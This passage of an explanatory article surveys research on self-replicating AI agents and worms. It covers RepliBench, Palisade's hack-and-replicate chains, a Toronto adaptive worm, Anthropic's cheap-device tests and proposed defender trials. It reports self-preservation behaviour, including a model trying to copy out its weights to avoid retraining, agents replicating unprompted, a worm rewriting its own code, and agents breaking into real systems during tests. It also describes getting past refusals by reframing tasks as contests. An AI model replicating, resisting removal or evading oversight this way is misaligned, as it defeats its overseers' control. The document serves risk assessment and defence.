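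Still, notes would meet two of Lewontin's conditions, because instances write different notes and their successors inherit them. The third would hold if better notes led to more copies, as seems likely for a model trying to install itself on new devices. If the number of copies were proportional to the success rate, an instance with the best notes would leave nearly 1.9 copies (84/45) for each one left by an instance without notes. A variant with that advantage would rise from 0.1 percent of a population to half in about 11 generations. A variant with a success rate of 61 percent would take about 23.

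That calculation assumes that lines don't share notes with each other. If all the copies shared their notes, they would improve together and there would be few differences for selection to act on. This could be worse for the people trying to remove the copies, because a method that one copy discovered could reach the whole population within hours. Through selection, the method would become common only once that copy's descendants outnumbered the rest.

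Learning also changes what happens in a clean-up. In the earlier example, the resistant kind had to exist before the first sweep, because ordinary copies couldn't become resistant. A copy that could learn, and that survived a sweep by luck, might work out what had removed the others and write down how to avoid it next time. But the notes could be wrong, and a checksum can't detect bad advice. If a line of copies inherited mistaken notes about how to set up a device and did worse than its ancestors as a result, selection would remove those notes.

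### Agents made of a few text files

Some AI agents can be copied without copying the model they run on. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses agents like those built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out long tasks. Each agent is distinguished from the others by a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that describe its personality, its aims and what it has done. The rest of the program is available to anyone, and the agent can use a model on a company's servers.

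An agent could therefore copy itself by renting a server, installing OpenClaw, uploading its files and starting the program. A large model may take up a terabyte, about 20 million times as much data as the agent's files. In the post's harmless example, a user asks her agent to copy itself to a rented server, and it does so overnight. Copying would be worrying if nobody had asked for it or nobody was paying attention. The agent would also need to pay for the server and the model, although some servers are free and agents have already earned small amounts of money.

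These files could vary much more easily than an ordinary worm. An agent changes them whenever it adds a line to its history or rewrites its aims, and the new version usually still works. Ray had to design special instructions so that programs could survive random changes. Language models have a similar tolerance that nobody intended, because they can follow instructions that have a spelling mistake or are missing a sentence. Two agents could also combine parts of their files, so a useful trick could spread beyond one line of descent.

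The post concludes that if such agents started to spread, the ones best at surviving and spreading would become more common, and that people might be able to stop them only early in this process. For example, a company might try to clean up the agents by refusing to run its model for any it recognised. Agents that always used that company would stop, while those whose files included an instruction to switch to another company would survive and pass the instruction on.

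This could go only so far, because the files can't give an agent abilities that the underlying model lacks, and they can't easily remove habits the model learned in training, such as refusing to run a scam. As long as an agent depends on a company's model, the company controls part of what the agent inherits. These limits weaken as models that anyone can download become good enough to run such agents. The post describes the likely harm as comparable to that of computer viruses and much less serious than the escape of a powerful model. Its argument is about what could happen, and it doesn't describe any population in which anyone has measured selection.

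### How to tell whether selection is happening

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how regulators could tell whether an AI system is able to evolve. They would check for five properties:

- It can start new instances without a person's help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting or further training.
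- Something favours some versions over others, such as a test score, popularity with users or success at avoiding removal.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or a rented server.

They would also require developers to record the ancestry of each version. The list is a good way to find systems that need watching before release. It doesn't show that selection is happening, because a system could have all five properties while every version left about the same number of copies.

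Investigators studying a population that has already escaped would have to collect copies at different times and places, sort them by inherited differences, and see whether one variant was becoming more common. In the example with a relative growth of 1.2, a sample of 1,000 copies would contain about one copy of the variant at the start and about 30 after 19 generations, so investigators could notice the change while most of the population was still ordinary.

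A variant's rising share of the copies doesn't by itself prove that selection is acting. The variant's first copy may have landed on a network with many vulnerable computers, or its author may still be releasing it. Luck is a less likely explanation if the same change becomes common independently in several places. For example, a few of the same mutations appear in separate outbreaks of vaccine-derived poliovirus.

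A falling success rate in repeated clean-ups is a useful warning but has the same problem, since the remaining copies may just be in places that are hard to reach. Investigators could test this by putting descendants of the survivors on a sealed network of ordinary machines, together with copies collected before the first clean-up, and repeating the clean-up there. If both kinds disappear equally often, the original survivors lasted because of where they were. If the survivors' descendants consistently leave more copies under the same conditions, and their own copies keep the advantage, selection has changed the population.

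## What experiments with self-copying AI agents have shown

Nobody has reported a population of AI agents spreading by itself, so the evidence comes from experiments on closed networks. For a malfunctioning agent to become a lasting problem, it has to make a working copy of itself, and that copy has to make further copies. New copies also have to appear faster than people remove them, and some have to survive a determined clean-up. The main experiments have tested the copying, where progress has been quick, but nobody was trying to remove the copies in any of them.

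### Making one working copy

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which tests the parts of replication separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues gave AI models 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources such as computers, getting a model's weights, installing the model on a new computer, and keeping it running there. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run the model. The institute reports that the seven models it tested were good at obtaining computers but struggled to install copies and keep access to them. Black and colleagues concluded that the models weren't yet a credible threat but were improving fast.

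One of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of independent tries will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. It may be the right measure for a program that can keep trying, but replication also requires every step to work in the same attempt. If each of eight steps works 80 percent of the time, the whole sequence works only 17 percent of the time. The institute cautioned that a model that passed every task might still fail to replicate itself.

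A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), they told an agent on one machine to take over another and install a model there, along with the software and instructions the model needed to work as an agent. In an earlier experiment they cite, an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) had copied itself in 70 percent of attempts, but it already had access to the target machine. Palisade's agents had to break in first. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered a question.

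| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 in 36 runs | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 in 37 runs | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 in 36 runs | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 in 47 runs | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 in 85 runs | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 in 36 runs | 33% |
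| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 in 47 runs | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 in 25 runs | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 in 31 runs | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 in 48 runs | 33% |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The numbers in the Qwen models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters, the individual values that make up a model's weights.

The Claude and GPT models installed another model because they had no access to their own weights, which their makers keep private, so only the Qwen results show a model copying itself. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made 29 working copies of Qwen and none of itself. Any further copying would have depended on the Qwen model, which succeeded much less often than Claude did.

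Claude Opus 4.5 had more trouble installing a working model than breaking in. It took full control of the target in all 37 runs but got a working model running in only six. Opus 4.6, released three months later, took control about as often, so nearly all of its improvement came from the installation. Installing copies was also one of the weak points in RepliBench, and the improvement in Opus 4.6 suggests that this weakness went away quickly.

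### Copies that make further copies

A copy that can answer a question may still be unable to copy itself. To test whether copies could, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed a copy. They repeatedly started that copy from the saved state, each time telling it to take over a new machine with a different weakness, and later did the same with a copy of the copy. Excluding refusals, the copy succeeded in 10 of 114 attempts (9 percent), and the copy's copy succeeded in 6 of 94 (6 percent). The original's rate was 19 percent. The copies weren't necessarily getting worse, since they all had the same weights and the targets changed at each stage.

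A population can grow even if most attempts fail. If a copy makes *a* attempts before someone removes it, and each succeeds with probability *s*, its reproduction number is

R = as

so growth requires more than 1/*s* attempts. At an 81 percent success rate, two attempts are enough. At 6 in 94, it takes 16. Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for an organisation to detect an intruder. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts and have an R of about 15. That would require 240 suitable machines within reach, though, and the experiment didn't test whether a copy could find any, because the researchers gave each one the name of its target.

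Refusals would slow the spread, because a copy that refuses the task produces no copies of its own. In the last stage, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs. If refusals count as failures, its success rate was 1.4 percent, and a copy would need about 70 attempts to produce one more. But the model never refused in the stage before. Air and colleagues found that describing the task as a contest or a safety test could get around refusals, and anyone with an open model's weights can train it not to refuse.

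They also ran one unbroken chain across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the Canadian machine. It took over the American machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on the prompt, and the copy did the same to the machine in Finland. The third copy was running in India after 2 hours and 41 minutes, ready to continue, when the researchers ended the test. This is clear evidence that a copy of a copy works, but not of growth, because each copy had only one machine to attack and so R couldn't be more than one.

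The Decoder reports that Palisade's researchers think anyone trying to shut down a self-copying agent would face a "jurisdictional nightmare". The PlugX clean-up supports this view, since most of the countries that asked about it did not take part.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues in a group led from the University of Toronto, describes a worm that runs on an open AI model small enough for a single graphics chip. The group released the worm on a sealed network of 33 machines built to resemble a company's, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. In 15 seven-day trials, each starting from one agent, the worm took control of 23.1 machines on average and put working copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chain of copies in a trial averaged about five generations, and the longest in any trial was seven.

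An R of 1.5 would produce roughly twenty copies in five generations. This estimate is crude and probably low, since the newest copies had little time to reproduce and the worm was running out of machines. If it were right, defenders could shrink the population by removing just over a third of the copies in each generation before they reproduced. That sounds achievable, although nobody was removing copies in the experiment.

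The worm also needed outside help to start. At the beginning of each trial, machines outside the network ran the model for it, standing in for victims it had supposedly captured earlier. Most machines in the network couldn't run the model, so the copies on them sent every decision to a copy on a machine with a graphics chip. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the captured machines wouldn't neutralise the worm, because the rest would share out the work and could retake machines that people had cleaned. But if defenders disabled every machine running the model, the remaining copies couldn't decide what to do next. Defenders should therefore look for those machines first.

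On several occasions, a copy of the worm that had failed to break in or to replicate rewrote parts of its own code, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers concluded that they couldn't rely on any safeguard on a machine the worm controlled, so they put all their barriers outside the virtual machines, where it couldn't reach them. The stop message at Xerox PARC worked as an off switch because that worm never changed the code that responded to it.

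### Why patching one flaw is no longer enough

Guan and colleagues call their worm a "fundamentally new threat". Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so computer owners could stop them by patching a known set of flaws. This worm inspects each machine, generates an attack for it and tries something else if that fails.

Suppose there are 20 flaws, each present independently on one machine in ten. A traditional worm that uses one of them can enter 10 percent of machines, and patching that flaw on every machine stops it completely. A worm that can use any of the 20 can enter 88 percent of machines (1 − 0.9²⁰), and still 86 percent after the same patch. Owners would have to fix 14 of the 20 flaws on every machine to protect just over half the machines.

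Publishing a patch may also help the worm. In the experiment, the worm looked up published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model had finished training. Many organisations had not patched against WannaCry after two months, and a worm that could act on a warning within days would leave them much less time.

Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who has built AI systems, sees less that is new. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, he described Palisade's agents as "a worm with a planner attached". This fits both experiments, but the planner makes a single patch nearly useless. Broader defences don't depend on knowing which flaw the worm will use. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks so that one captured machine can't reach the rest, and using the same kind of agent to find and fix flaws before a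 worm finds them. In the example, an owner who fixed all 20 flaws would be just as safe from this worm as from an old one. People would therefore lose the quick remedy of a single patch and have to rely on slower, more expensive ones.

### Small models on cheap devices

Palisade's agents could copy themselves only to machines with powerful graphics chips and plenty of storage. The largest Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and few servers on the internet can run it yet. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

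In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, separately tested several parts of the idea that self-copying agents could run on household devices. In some tests, a small model set itself up on unfamiliar hardware and left notes for its successors. In another, they linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, bought for about $55 each, to run Gemma4-26B, an open model with about 26 billion parameters. The boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token averages roughly three quarters of a word, so a 100-word paragraph would take almost six minutes. The test shows that such a model can run on cheap devices, but it did not involve any self-copying.

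Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a separate test in which an agent spread across a network of eight emulated Android devices, which are programs that imitate a device on a larger computer. The agent started on the network and reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had turned off a security check, so they treat the result as an upper bound. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

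GLM-5.2, the model that directed the spread, ran on a separate server rather than on any of the eight devices. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. On each device it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size. Like Claude in Palisade's test, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. Switching off its server would have stopped the spread, because no other open model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2, even when it could ask a larger model for help.

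Zhou and Freeman expect small models (those with up to 30 billion parameters) to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The forecast relies on an index of general ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI, so it assumes that a small model with the same score as GLM-5.2 would be equally good at replicating.

The forecast could be too slow. Qwen3.6-27B is within the size limit, and in May it had already copied itself along Palisade's chain of machines, though on servers with powerful chips. The Toronto worm also ran on a fairly small model. Guan and colleagues credit the worm's success to the software around the model, which broke each attack into small steps and supplied facts the model didn't know. Better software of this kind could make small models capable enough even if the models themselves don't improve.

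AI progress in general may also be speeding up. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But that estimate covers only one company's largest models, and small open models may not improve as quickly. By mid-November, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, which lists work by the team that ran the replication tests, featured a newer post on GLM-5.3's hacking abilities but no new replication test.

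Even a capable small model would run slowly on these TV boxes. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that, at that speed, a model with 9 billion parameters would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a working model on a new device, and Gemma4-26B would need 71 to 150 hours. If every attempt worked and nobody removed any copies, those would be roughly the doubling times. If half the attempts failed, the number of copies would grow by half in each period, and the doubling time would be about 70 percent longer.

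If an agent copied itself to a new device in 28 hours and every copy kept doing the same, one copy would become more than two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Kimwolf, a recent botnet (a large group of hijacked devices under one controller), had about two million devices. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting that many would take 6,300 years of an agent's time at 28 hours each, which is correct but misleading because the copies would share the work. Real growth would be slower than doubling every 28 hours, since some attempts would fail and people would remove some copies, but reaching two million wouldn't take thousands of years.

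The article's other comparison is more reassuring. If each copy of Gemma4-26B needed 15 devices, two million devices would hold only about 133,000 copies, with about as much total computing power as 40 H100 data-centre chips. A replicator might do better by running the model only on the faster devices and using ordinary code for routine work, but that would require skills that nobody has tested in small models.

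### Whether agents start copying without being told to

In the replication tests, people told the agents to spread. Whether an agent would start by itself matters a great deal for accidents but hardly matters for deliberate attacks, because a person who wants to release a worm will give the same instruction.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, published by Zhang and colleagues in September 2025, tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, the agents had access to a cluster of computers and faced the kind of demands that arise in running a real service. More than half of the models tested tried to replicate. A model could do this without any wish to survive, because starting another instance is a normal way to cope with more work. The result resembles the failure the Gradient Institute warned of, in which an agent starts helpers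 that nobody authorised. But the cluster was there for the agents to use, so the experiment shows a tendency to make copies rather than an ability to spread to other people's machines.

In other cases, models have mostly copied themselves unprompted only after a specific trigger. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests between 2023 and 2025, although the models' success rate when told to replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent.

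Agents have also broken into real systems by accident. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models did so during cybersecurity tests that unexpectedly had internet access. These failures were serious but contained, because none of the models started a self-sustaining population of copies. Each was pursuing its assigned task and still depended on Anthropic's servers to run.

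Anthropic did not discover a break-in from January until August, which provides a rare figure for how long an incident can go unnoticed. The company had found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which a model might have reached the internet, but that search missed the January break-in. After discovering it, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. If the number of copies of an agent doubled every three days, it could double about 70 times in seven months, far more than it would need to fill any network.

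### Copies against defenders

The most common objection to these experiments is that they were too easy. In both the Palisade and Toronto tests, the researchers put at least one weakness in every target, and no security software was in place to stop the agents. Guan and colleagues say they didn't test whether their worm could find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones. If only one machine in 100 is vulnerable, an agent with a 33 percent success rate on vulnerable machines needs about 300 attempts to make one copy. It may be able to recognise most secure machines quickly, but each one it tries gives someone another chance to notice.

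In some ways, though, the tests made things harder for the agents. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped their worm hide or resist removal, and Air and colleagues didn't train any model to replicate, but a criminal would have no reason to avoid either. Faster models have come out since, so success rates on the same tests would probably be higher today.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, has objected that the files are conspicuously large. The Slammer worm fit in a single small message, whereas Palisade's largest model had to move 119 gigabytes for each copy. Air and colleagues reply that companies working on AI routinely move files of that size, and that their agents moved the files in several ways, sometimes by downloading the model from a public website. That is a good answer for an AI company's network, but a hospital or an accounting firm would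 have more reason to notice such a large transfer.

Anthropic accepts the point about file size for household devices as well. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes the trade-off between stealth and speed: gigabytes of model files arriving on a newly infected device, or unusual traffic between devices that share a model, would stand out. A copy could attract less attention by working more slowly, but if it halved its rate of attempts, it would have to last twice as long to keep R the same. Detection would still depend on someone monitoring the device, and few households check what their television box is downloading.

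In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls Anthropic's report an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the warning, because it is mostly about open models that compete with Anthropic's own. The warning also fits poorly with the company's safety policy. According to Air and colleagues, the policy once treated autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger them.

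Martin is right that running a model on cheap computers is not a crisis. But the Toronto researchers don't sell AI models, and their worm went further than anything in Anthropic's tests. In the same article, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is reasonable to consider AI models spreading by themselves, but warns against treating it as a prediction because nobody knows how likely it is.

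The experiments have shown that an open model can make a working copy of itself and that the copy can make another. They haven't shown that copies can multiply faster than they are removed, or that they can survive a clean-up. No experiment has shown a small model completing the whole copying process on cheap devices.

To test whether R stays above one against an active defence, researchers would need a sealed network with many more machines than the copies could fill during the trial. Most of the machines should be as well protected as those on real networks, and a separate team should try to find and remove the copies with the usual tools. The trial should start with several copies in different places, because a single line can die out by chance, and the researchers should record which copy made each new one. They could then follow a group of early copies until each was removed, and average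 the number of copies each had made. Stopping sooner would undercount the copies made by those that lasted longest.

Such a test would need to follow about 60 copies to distinguish an R of 1.5 from an R of 1 with reasonable confidence, and about 250 if R were 1.2, because the number of offspring in the birth-death model varies so much from copy to copy. The Toronto network, with 33 machines, was too small for either. Researchers should also repeat the test with larger starting groups, since collaborating agents may multiply only above a certain number.

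To test whether the copies can survive, the defenders would have to attempt a complete clean-up partway through the trial, then wait several doubling times to see whether any copies returned. If any did, the defenders would try a second and third time to see whether the same methods still worked. Some trials should give the defenders no warning, because a team that knows a worm is coming will be more alert than Anthropic was when it missed a break-in for seven months.
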